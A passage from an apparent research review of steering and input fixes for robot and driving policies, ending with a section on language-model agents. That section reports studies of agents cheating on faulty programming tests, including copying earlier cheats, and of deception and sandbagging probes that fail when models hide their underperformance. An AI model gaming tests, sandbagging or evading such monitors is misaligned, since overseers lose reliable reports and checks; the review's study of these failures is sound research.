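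Results on other tasks are more favourable. The researchers also ran X-VLA on LIBERO's Goal suite, and OpenVLA on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a dataset of robot demonstrations. For height, they reported the area above a threshold, which is the total amount by which the gripper exceeds a set height over the whole rollout.

| Steering | X-VLA: mean height | X-VLA: area above threshold | X-VLA: success | BridgeData: mean speed | BridgeData: success, steering for speed |
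|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.041 m | 162 | 59% | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 1.020 m | 627 | 25% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 1.046 m | 183 | 60% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 1.037 m | 400 | 60% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

On X-VLA, the learned controller more than doubled the area while the success rate held steady. But the gripper's mean height and 95th-percentile height both fell slightly. The area probably grew because the rollouts lasted longer, which can increase it even when the gripper goes no higher.

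The BridgeData speed result is harder to dismiss, because success rose instead of collapsing under the learned controller. Mean speed increased by 26%, about half as much as with fixed steering. When the goal was height on the same tasks, the two methods reached almost the same area (48.1 for the learned controller and 48.0 for fixed steering), but the learned controller succeeded 47.6% of the time and fixed steering only 12.5%. This comparison is fairer than one between a strong edit and a weak one because the amount of steering was nearly equal, although the area measure has the same flaw here as on X-VLA.

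### Edits that clearly changed behaviour

Buurmeijer and colleagues report larger changes in behaviour, some on a physical robot. They fitted probes to rollouts of the unsteered π0.5, then tested whether steering that adjusts to a probe's reading could change how the robot grasped an object or which object it took. They compared their method with rewording the instruction and with Häon and colleagues' method of clamping neurons chosen by the words associated with them.

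| Preferred choice | No steering | Reworded instruction | Neurons chosen by words | Probe-based steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic bowl, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The simulated test used 100 rollouts per method, and each physical test used 50. In the physical tests, the robot picked up whichever object it reached for under every method, so steering did not impair its grasping. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test whether the robot could then load the blender or the oven. Even 50 safe choices out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, which would be high for a robot that might put a fork in a blender. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee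 safety.

They also tried to keep the simulated arm's lift height below 10 cm in one test and above 20 cm in another. Their steering met both limits far more often than the unsteered policy did, and task success stayed high. Clamping neurons chosen by words met the upper limit in about 74% of rollouts and the lower limit in none. But clipping the motor commands also worked well. An engineer can calculate height directly from the arm's motion, so limiting it doesn't require editing activations. Steering is more useful for behaviour that no simple rule on the commands captures, such as choosing between a mug's rim and its handle.

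The largest controlled test comes from flying robots. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a small network that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and chose features whose strength correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change. A second network then edited each chosen feature at every step,

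ℓ′ = mℓ + c

where ℓ is the feature's strength, and m and c depend on the current situation. This second network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the new behaviour and a penalty for crashing. Because it trained on rollouts of the edited policy, it encountered the situations that its own edits produced, much as DAgger does.

The researchers tested three new behaviours: following a set speed profile, flying in square formations, and avoiding surveillance cameras that the original policy had never encountered. They tested each behaviour in 1,000 simulated environments, which were the same for every method.

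| | Speed profile | Formation | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure (lower is better) | Speed error, m/s | Formation error | Sightings per episode |
| Behaviour, no steering | 0.322 | 0.280 | 3,597 |
| Behaviour, steered | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1,151 |
| Robots that reached their goal safely, no steering | 88.8% | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Robots that reached their goal safely, steered | 89.9% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
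| Episodes with a collision, no steering | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Episodes with a collision, steered | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Steering changed behaviour by a factor of three or more, and almost as many robots reached their goals as before. However, when the quadrotors avoided cameras, collisions happened in nearly four times as many episodes. Das and colleagues report this as a fall in the collision-free rate from 99.1% to 96.5%. Where the cameras covered most of the room, some robots also stayed out of sight by stopping short of their goals.

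In a control experiment, inserting the autoencoder without any edits left formation flying almost unchanged, so the gains came from the edits. Fixed-strength steering along one feature raised the formation error to 0.466, caused collisions in 78% of episodes, and brought no robot safely to its goal. An adapted version of Buurmeijer and colleagues' probe-based method caused few collisions but made the formation slightly worse. When the learned edits changed the whole 30-number activation vector instead of selected features, only 13% of robots reached their goals safely. This variant removed both the autoencoder and the feature selection, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

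Das and colleagues also flew the formation task on small physical quadrotors, but they show only example flights, with no success or collision rates. Their policy is far smaller than a VLA and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to robots that learned by copying people.

### Steering towards success

The methods described so far try to add a behaviour without breaking the task. Two others steer towards task success, using a few rollouts that a person or a simulator has labelled as successes or failures. Such a method would be a useful safety fix if the hazard came from clumsy execution, such as an arm that drops things.

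Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, describe a gate that turns some directions in the activations down more than others. They collect activations from one layer while the policy acts and compute their covariance matrix R, which records how much the activations vary in each direction. The matrix

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

then multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + a⁻²), where a is a constant. With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. The researchers compute one such matrix from successful rollouts and another from failed ones. They combine the two so that the result keeps directions that vary a lot in successes but not in failures. While the robot runs, the activation vector h becomes

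h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

where C is now the combined matrix and β sets the strength. If C would cut a direction to 20% and β is 0.5, that direction keeps 60%. Although β is fixed, the size of the edit changes with the activations, because the gate multiplies them instead of adding a constant.

For each task, Miao and colleagues used 15 rollouts to fit the gate and choose its settings, and 30 new ones to test it. On LIBERO's ten long tasks, their steering raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 80%. A more common form of steering, which adds the average difference between activations from successful and failed rollouts, raised it by only 4 points. Fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts lowered it slightly.

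The LIBERO gain comes from a deliberately weak policy, an early training checkpoint of π0.5. The researchers used it because the fully trained version rarely fails on these tasks and they needed examples of failure. Their tests on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, included two fully trained policies. Success rose from 59% to 75% for GR00T N1.5 and from 32% to 46% for a diffusion policy. On a physical arm, π0.5's average success over three tasks rose by about 40 percentage points, with 15 trials per task.

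*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a version of COAST that steers towards successes without subtracting failures, and found much less benefit. Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, it changed average success by between −0.6 and +3 points. On three tasks with a physical robot, success fell from 31% to 21%. Using the simpler version can't fully explain the weaker results, because in Miao and colleagues' own RoboCasa tests that version improved π0.5 by 16 points, as much as the full method did. Differences in the tasks, checkpoints or settings may account for the rest.

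Zhou and colleagues test COAST against their own method, SteerAct, which edits a single autoencoder feature and only at certain times. To choose the feature, they collect 24 labelled rollouts per task. For every three readings of a feature, they note the order of the values, such as low, high, middle. How often each of the six possible orders occurs gives the feature a profile for that rollout. They pick the feature whose profiles differ most between successes and failures. They don't need to name this feature, and it may have no clear meaning.

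During a new rollout, SteerAct compares the feature's profile so far with the stored ones. It steers only if the rollout has produced enough readings for a reliable comparison and the profile is closer to the failures. It then tries several positive and negative strengths and applies the one it predicts will bring the profile closest to the successes.

| Policy and benchmark | No steering | SteerAct |
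|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 (nine two-armed tasks) | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| π0.5, DexJoCo (nine tasks with a robot hand) | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin 2.0 | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM, DexJoCo | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| π0.5, three tasks on a physical robot | 31.1% | 52.2% |

Each simulated average covers 1,800 new rollouts, and all the gains are larger than chance would explain. Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% over the unsteered policies, although the simulated figures in the table give 13% to 15%. Success improved in 34 of the 36 simulated combinations of task and policy. The 21-point gain in the physical test is much less precise because each method had only 90 trials.

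The location of the edit mattered too. Steering π0.5's action expert instead of its vision-language part gave average success rates of 70.9% on RoboTwin and 33.3% on the physical robot, both barely above the unsteered policy. COAST edits the action expert, so the two teams disagree about the best place to intervene.

### When to leave the policy alone

SteerAct's timing is based on the idea that an edit can't help much when the policy is already doing the right thing, but can still do harm. Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RL²-VLA*. They ran π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on situations from recorded robot data and compared its actions with the demonstrator's. They used the 1,024 situations with the largest errors to represent states where the policy is failing, and the 1,024 with the smallest errors to represent states it already handles. Their steering blends π0's motion with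 that of a second, smaller policy instead of editing activations, but the question of when to steer is the same.

In the failing states, steering reduced the action error more than any alternative the researchers tried. In the states that π0 already handled, it was among the worst methods, and rewording the instruction gave smaller errors. Part of this pattern comes from the design, because almost any change will increase the error when π0's action already nearly matches the demonstrator's. The researchers also assumed a perfect judge that always picked the best of several candidate actions, which no deployed robot has. Because the experiment used recorded data, it cannot show whether the extra error in the states π0 already handled would make a robot fail.

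Zhou and colleagues ran the missing rollouts on eight tasks from VLABench, another simulated benchmark. They switched off parts of SteerAct's timing and ran 200 rollouts per task for each setting.

| When SteerAct may steer π0.5 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 23.6% |
| Without either check | 22.4% |
| After a fixed delay of 10 decisions | 24.6% |
| After a fixed delay of 20 decisions | 24.9% |
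| When the rollout resembles failures, even with few readings | 23.1% |
| Once there are enough readings, even if the rollout resembles successes | 29.9% |
| Only when both checks pass | 36.1% |

Steering gained more than 12 points with both checks and lost slightly with neither, using the same feature and the same way of choosing the strength. Choosing the strength adaptively mattered less. On RoboTwin, the method scored 77.7%, and a fixed strength with the usual checks scored about 76%. This is consistent with the earlier failures of fixed-strength steering, because those edits were applied at every step. The result also fits the bound on shifted states, which is tighter for edits that change fewer actions.

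*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on policies that guide a robot through a building by following written instructions. The researchers averaged the activations recorded during a wanted behaviour, subtracted the average for an unwanted one, and added a multiple of the difference while the robot ran. A person decided when to steer. In real-world trials, the success rate was 37.2% without steering and 74.4% with it.

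That doubling overstates the edit's known effect, because an operator applied it only after seeing the policy fail. Runs that were going well never received the edit, so it could not make them fail. If the steered total includes those runs, it could not have been below 37.2%, even if the edit were useless.

Steered runs also got an extra chance. If the operator had let the robot try again without steering, and each attempt had the same independent 37.2% chance of success, retries would have rescued 37.2% of the failed runs and raised the total success rate to about 61%. The real figures would probably have been lower, because failures tend to repeat for the same reason. Steering rescued about 59% of the failed runs, which suggests that it helped. To measure how much, the researchers would need to give some failed runs a second attempt without the edit, or with a random edit of the same size.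 They would also need to steer some runs from the start to find out how often the edit makes a run fail that would have succeeded, since a robot working alone has no operator to tell it when it is failing.

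## What happens when a fix removes or reroutes a misleading input?

Hiding a misleading input, or changing how an input reaches the action, can greatly improve how a policy acts. Error on recorded data is a poor guide to which input to hide, because a policy that relies on the misleading input often has lower error than one that doesn't. In a recent study, a robot with a rerouted force signal succeeded on every attempt, but the mechanism the researcher measured offline explains only part of the improvement.

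### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two cloned driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well. The policy with the visible dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion.

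A hypothetical example shows why this failure is hard to detect in recordings. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second, the driver stops once a minute, and the brake light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong on two frames a minute, the one where the driver starts to brake and the one where he lets go. Its error rate is 2 in 600, or 0.3%. A policy that watches for pedestrians and brakes half a second late is wrong on 5 frames in 600, or 0.8%. But when the copying policy drives, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

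Testing on held-back recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the expert controls the light in those too. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this by adding the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, a small number on the screen showed the last move. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower error on held-back recordings than the one that didn't, but scored fewer points when it played.

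They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others (2019), set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower held-out error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The collision counts varied widely, though all three driving measures favoured the policy without past positions.

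Robot policies learn similar shortcuts from regularities in their demonstrations. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a food-packing task in which every demonstration began with two burgers on the table and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the task, policies lost track of which steps they had completed. The paper concludes that the models turn such regularities into rigid rules.

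Some researchers dispute the causal explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites the view that these failures come from the shift in visited states when a policy's actions feed back into its inputs. On either account, the failure appears only once the policy acts. The paper also notes that each known case has needed its own fix, unless the developer could query the expert as in DAgger, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

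### Choosing the inputs by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of inputs and then find out which set works. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, so they train a single network to handle all of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

G is a list of n ones and zeros, and X ⊙ G is the observation X with every input marked zero blanked out. The network also receives G, which shows which inputs are missing. Training draws a new random G each time. In the driving example, the same network learns to drive both with and without the brake light as an input.

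The researchers then choose G in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** They run the policy with randomly chosen input sets and pick out the states where different sets lead to the most different actions. An expert labels those states, and the method favours the inputs that best reproduce the expert's choices.
- **Rollouts.** They run the policy with one input set and record the total reward. A linear regression over many such runs gives each input a weight, and the method increasingly tries sets made up of inputs with high weights.

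Thirty inputs make over a billion possible sets, but the regression keeps the search short by fitting only 31 numbers. To do this, it assumes that each input helps or harms independently of the others.

On two simulated control tasks, the rollout method needed only tens of runs to nearly match a policy that had never received the previous action, and it kept exactly the inputs the expert had used. Expert queries also worked on these tasks and used far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, a separate network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as the inputs. Rollouts improved the score in all three games, but expert queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

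Held-out error could not have guided this choice, because the brake light does predict braking in the recordings and a search for the lowest error would keep it. A more refined statistical test also fails. On one of the control tasks, De Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two genuine causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, while the misleading input carried 0.027. All three values are close to zero because the previous state and action largely determine the current inputs, which leaves little for any of them to add. Distinguishing a cause from an input that is only correlated with the action requires changing the input or letting the policy act.

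### Later ways to hide or discourage an input

Randomising the starting state can be enough to identify a misleading input. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) do this and record how the expert responds. Their algorithm keeps an input only if its first value depends on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's next few actions. In a simulated pole-balancing task, a coloured square showed the previous push. The square's first colour was almost unrelated to the starting state, so the algorithm hid the square. In rollouts, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. On a simulated two-joint arm, the algorithm's policy beat ordinary behaviour cloning but did worse than a policy trained with the misleading signal covered by hand, probably because the image encoder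 had mixed that signal with useful ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the rollout method to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. When the researchers removed them, the success rate of ordinary cloning fell from 89% to 23%. With an input set chosen by rollouts, the success rate was 96% with the extra cubes and 82% without them. A randomly chosen set gave 48% without them, so part of the benefit may come from training on random sets and the rest from the choice of set. Demonstrations that varied the number and positions of cubes worked better (91%) when they included enough scenes with few cubes, but they require the developer to guess what will change.

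Other methods use information from the demonstrator about what matters. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) tracked people's eyes while they played or drove, then penalised the network when its strongest activations lay away from where the person had looked. In the CARLA simulator, this raised the driving score by about 8% over ordinary cloning, on both familiar and new routes. On 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, the average gain was 27%. By the paper's figures, though, the gaze-trained policy did as well in only 4 of the 15 games as an ordinary clone that had never seen the printed action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say the method is not designed for policies that copy their own past actions. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) instead has people attach markers to the relevant objects and describe what they are doing. Dai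 and colleagues report higher success rates in simulation and on a real robot arm, especially in situations that nobody had demonstrated.

A misleading input can also be useful. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot in a windy maze, with a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that use the compass steer the robot into walls when the wind changes. Methods that model cause and effect ignore the compass and navigate by position, joint angles and velocity, which leaves them without a direct reading of the robot's heading.

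Fixes that direct a policy's attention with a cue make the policy depend on that cue. The policies in *ResCue* (2026) receive a mask that marks the target object. They succeeded in 56.5% of rollouts with a correct mask and 46.9% without a mask, but in only 24.6% when the mask marked the wrong object. A developer who adds such a cue therefore needs to know how often it will be wrong in use.

### A robot that felt contact and kept pressing

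Sometimes a policy has the input it needs but responds to it in the wrong way. Lee (2026), in *How Force Enters Matters*, studied a robot arm that picks up cases of battery cells with a suction cup. The cells tolerate at most 15 newtons (N) of contact force. The only camera is too far away to show the height of the stack to within a few millimetres, so the arm has to use force to determine when to stop. Lee fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 100 demonstrations by a scripted expert, which lowered the cup, pressed to a randomly chosen force, backed off, and lifted the case once the cup had sealed. The policy received force and torque readings from the wrist and a signal indicating the seal. On the robot, it kept pressing after contact until a separate safety system intervened.

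Lee's fix gives the policy no new information. A fixed formula turns the existing readings into a short summary of whether there is contact, how strong it is and whether the cup has sealed. A small added layer then uses the summary to adjust h, the activations that carry the robot's state:

h′ = (1 + γ)h + β

The layer computes γ and β from the summary. Both start at zero, so adding the layer to a trained policy changes nothing until training resumes. Lee also removed the raw force readings from the policy's input, so force can affect the policy's actions only through the summary. The number for force strength has no upper limit, so a harder press than any in training produces a larger number and can produce a larger adjustment.

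Lee tested how each policy uses force by replacing the force readings in recorded moments from the descent and measuring how much of the commanded downward motion disappeared. At a response of 100%, the arm would stop, and above that it would back away. The test compared the original policy, the fixed one and two controls. One control had the new layer but kept the raw readings. The other was trained on summaries shuffled between moments, so they didn't match the real force. All four continued training from the same trained policy on the same demonstrations. Their errors on held-out recordings were indistinguishable, between 0.84 and 0.96 mm per step.

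| Policy | Response at first contact | Response at 8 N | Response at 12 N | Deepest simulated press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105% | 36% | 28% | 14.9 mm |
| Fixed | 94% | 31% | 115% | 9.8 mm |
| New layer, raw force kept | 111% | 42% | 30% | 11.9 mm |
| New layer, shuffled summary | 0% | About 0% | About 0% | 57.2 mm |

(The contact column is not comparable with the next two, because the arm was descending more than twice as fast in the moments used for the 8 N and 12 N tests.)

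At first contact, the original policy responded to force at least as strongly as the fixed one, so a test at that force alone would not have revealed a problem. As the force rose, the original's response weakened, while the fixed policy's grew until it commanded a retreat. Lee describes 12 N as beyond anything in the demonstrations. That is hard to reconcile with the expert's reported target forces of 8 to 15 N, so it is unclear how far the fixed policy was extrapolating.

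In the control that left the raw readings available, the policy kept using them and ignored the new layer completely. An engineer who adds a better route for a signal therefore has to close the old one, and cannot tell from imitation error whether the policy has switched. The shuffled control rules out the extra parameters and training as explanations for the fix's effect.

The last column of the table comes from a simple closed-loop simulation of pressing in which the cup never seals. The fixed policy stopped in all six episodes and the original in four. When Lee let the cup seal early, the original stopped within half a millimetre. It relied on the seal as its signal to stop, and that signal is absent when the arm presses too hard without sealing. But the simulated stack was far softer than the real one. About 15 mm of travel produced 13 N in the simulation, whereas the real stack resists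 with about 5 N per millimetre. Stopping after 9.8 mm would have been much too late on the robot.

### What the robot trials showed

On the robot, the original policy failed all three of its attempts, pressing with 15.4 to 18.7 N when the safety system stopped it. The fixed policy, which had the new force route, succeeded in all nine of its attempts, including three at a stack height absent from the demonstrations, with a median peak force of 2.5 N. The original ran at only one height, where it failed three times and the fixed policy succeeded three times. If the two policies were equally good and three of those six attempts succeeded, all three successes would go to the fixed policy by chance one time in 20. The forces are stronger evidence than the counts, because the fixed policy's hardest press, 14.5 N, was below the original's lightest.

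Lee trained the policy that made those nine picks separately from the one in the table, starting from the base model and using an earlier calibration of the force summary. The retrofitted policy, made by adding the layer to the original, never ran in closed loop on the robot. Lee tested its responses there only at frozen poses, with substituted force readings. In this test, its braking again grew faster with force than the original's and overtook it between 6 and 9 N. But the original's response also rose with force, whereas it had fallen on the recordings.

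The deployed policy braked far less than the retrofitted one. Its response rose from 3% at 8 N to 7% at 10 N and 13% at 12 N. The original policy, which failed every time, had a response of 28% at 12 N. The comparison is rough because each percentage is relative to that policy's own rate of descent, but braking of 13% probably doesn't explain the nine successes.

Lee's own calculation supports this. With a stack this stiff, the arm has to stop within about 2 mm of contact to stay under the limit. The policy gets a new observation only once every third of a second, and at the speeds implied by the offline figures the arm descends nearly 20 mm in that time, so a policy that waited for contact before braking would brake too late. Lee credits much of the success to a learned habit of approaching slowly, pressing deliberately and backing off, followed by the response to sustained force and the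 seal. In two of the nine picks the cup sealed with no measurable compression, so contact force cannot have stopped the arm. Braking may have mattered more in the two hardest presses, which reached 10.2 and 14.5 N and stopped short of the limit.

The habit does not explain everything either, because the original policy learned from the same demonstrations and still pressed too hard. The new route may have changed how well the policy learned the careful approach, but the experiments do not show how. A useful next trial would run the deployed policy on the robot with its force summary held at "no contact". If the robot still approached gently and stopped, live force readings would explain little of that behavior. The fix worked on this robot and this task, but an engineer who copied it for the wiping arm could not rely on the offline braking curve to predict the result, especially if her demonstrations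 lacked the careful approach.

### Does a driving plan depend on the pedestrian?

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed an input and read the action, as Lee did, to test whether the plans of six released driving policies depend on the people in front of the car. They took 246 recorded scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian from the image and compared the two plans. In another version they darkened the image to resemble night, which should not change the correct plan. A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images but in only 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased.

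The car was standing still in most of these scenes, where not moving is usually correct, so Yang and colleagues also tested the policies with the speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. Across all policies, scenes and speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within 1 metre of the pedestrian's later path in 787 cases. Only 15 of these (1.9%) showed real avoidance, defined as the pedestrian's presence shifting the plan by at least half a metre on average and adding at least half a metre of clearance. Changes to the plan did not reliably add clearance. Among 121 cases in which the pedestrian's presence moved the plan, 43 gained clearance and 42 lost it.

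On a different set of recorded scenes, darkening the image shifted the planned paths two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did. Policies that planned to drive farther generally had more collisions in their planned paths. DiffusionDrive's paths rarely reached the pedestrian because it planned to drive only half as far as a human driver did, much as LAW had avoided pedestrians by barely moving.

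These results are all offline, and 734 of the 787 cases used an invented speed. In many of those, the policy received images from a stationary car along with a signal that the car was moving, which is an odd combination. The other 53 cases used recorded speeds and included one real avoidance, a similar rate but a small sample. The plans also cover only 2.5 seconds, and a policy that ignores a pedestrian in one plan may respond in the next. The test is better suited to checking a fix's mechanism than its safety. If a fix makes a planner rely less on lighting and more on pedestrians, erasing the pedestrian should move its plans more than before, and in the right direction.

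### An attention mask and an emergency brake

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) tested an attention mask in closed loop on a driving VLA that often ran into slower or stationary vehicles. They suspected that the model relied too much on its own recent motion. Their mask limits how much of the camera image reaches the part of the network that plans the path. A small network gives each image patch a weight m between 0 and 1, with the average fixed at 0.2, and adds log m to the patch's attention score. A patch with m = 0.1 counts a tenth as much as it would with m = 1. Training favors masks that keep the patches showing where the car is meant to go.

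The emergency brake leaves the network alone. An ordinary object detector estimates the distance d to the nearest obstacle on the planned path and the speed c at which the car is closing on it. The brake then computes the deceleration needed to avoid a collision:

a = c² / 2g, where g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

The 2.5 metres are a safety gap, and the other term allows for a 0.4-second delay. If the car is 20 metres from a stopped vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, g is 13.5 metres and a is 3.7 m/s². The brake acts when a exceeds 3 m/s² or the safe gap has run out, so it would slow the car here.

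Hiratsuka and colleagues ran each version twice through the same 150 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator. The counts below are averages of the two runs.

| | Original | With mask | With mask and brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on recordings | 0.337 m | 0.341 m | Not applicable |
| Closed-loop score | 0.479 | 0.517 | 0.599 |
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 41.5 | 34 | 11 |
| Scenes where the car left the road | 22 | 22.5 | 29 |
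| Scenes where another car hit it from behind | 10.5 | 15 | 24 |

The mask raised the closed-loop score by 0.038, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.093, so the data are compatible with no effect. Recorded data gave little sign of an effect either. Switching the mask off in the trained model changed the average error from 0.341 to 0.339 metres, and shuffling its weights between patches changed it to 0.344. The researchers did not drive the trained model with its mask switched off, so even a clear closed-loop gain might have come from the masked model's extra training. The masked model's plans still included no slowing in 64% of front collisions, against 68% for the original.

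They also tried randomly hiding the car's motion history during training, a standard remedy for policies that copy their own past behavior. The score was 0.021 lower than with the mask alone, a difference again within the range of chance. That version had only brief additional training, so the result doesn't rule the remedy out.

The brake added 0.082, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.143, and removed about two-thirds of the remaining at-fault collisions. This gain may be overstated, since the researchers had tuned the brake's thresholds on recordings from the same 150 scenes. Some of it also reflects the benchmark's rules on fault. In the first pair of runs, 35 scenes ended in an at-fault collision without the brake. With it, nine of those earned full marks and nine still ended in an at-fault collision, but in another 11 a vehicle hit the car from behind, which the simulator doesn't count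 as the car's fault. Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that such sudden braking would be a serious hazard on a real road.

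## Do fixes to language models hold when the models act as agents?

Researchers have rarely tested interpretability fixes on language-model agents that carry out whole tasks. Most steering studies judge single replies. Experiments with agents suggest it is risky to assume those studies' results apply to them, because text that an agent or its teammates wrote earlier can greatly change what the same model does next.

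### An agent reads its own output

A language-model agent is a policy in the same sense as the network that controls the wiping arm. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent observes its context, all the text the model can read at that moment, including the request and a record of the work so far. Its action is also text, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software runs the command and adds it and its result to the context, and the model then writes its next action. If the agent wrongly decides at step 3 that the fault is in the date format, it will read that decision again at step 30.

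A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs by changing the physical scene, while a language model agent's mistakes also stay in its input as text. It is as if the driving policy with the brake light on its dashboard could see every pedal press since the start of the trip.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later steps. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and checked whether the model added correctly at turn 100 to whatever total it had been shown. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less often the model added correctly. This was true even of models with more than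 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. An error rate measured on correct histories therefore underestimates the error rate after the first mistake in a run.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But an agent that reasons can still copy bad behavior from its history. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. The agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that reasons before it acts. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw a record of a successful cheat, described as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 (86%) copied it.

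Cheating also carried over to new problems within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, where they saw none, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

Tests on long documents are a poor substitute for running the agent. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found that their scores on such tests correlated only weakly with their performance as agents, and hardly at all for coding and tool use.

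The meaning of a direction in the activations can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start and as non-factual at the end, and that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points. The paper studied conversations rather than tool-using runs, but we can infer that an edit tuned on opening messages might have a different effect by step 30 of an agent's run.

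### Probes and the text they read

Researchers often train a probe on one kind of text and hope it works on what the model writes in use. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports encouraging results for probes trained on one of two sets of texts, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other with simple role-playing scenarios. The probes were tested on Llama-3.3-70B's own responses in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading. They separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

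A probe can score well because the text reveals the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed such clues, including system prompts and written reasoning, and AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. Probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored 0.89 with the clues in place, but on models trained to underperform without mentioning it, they scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. A probe could likewise miss an agent that cheats without describing what it is doing.

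Training on a model's own text is not enough to solve this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that open models told under pressure in 12 settings. They then trained Gemma-3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not activation probes, so the result applies to probes only by analogy.

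Length causes a separate problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed.

| Probe | Short prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average that favours relevant tokens | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
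| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% |

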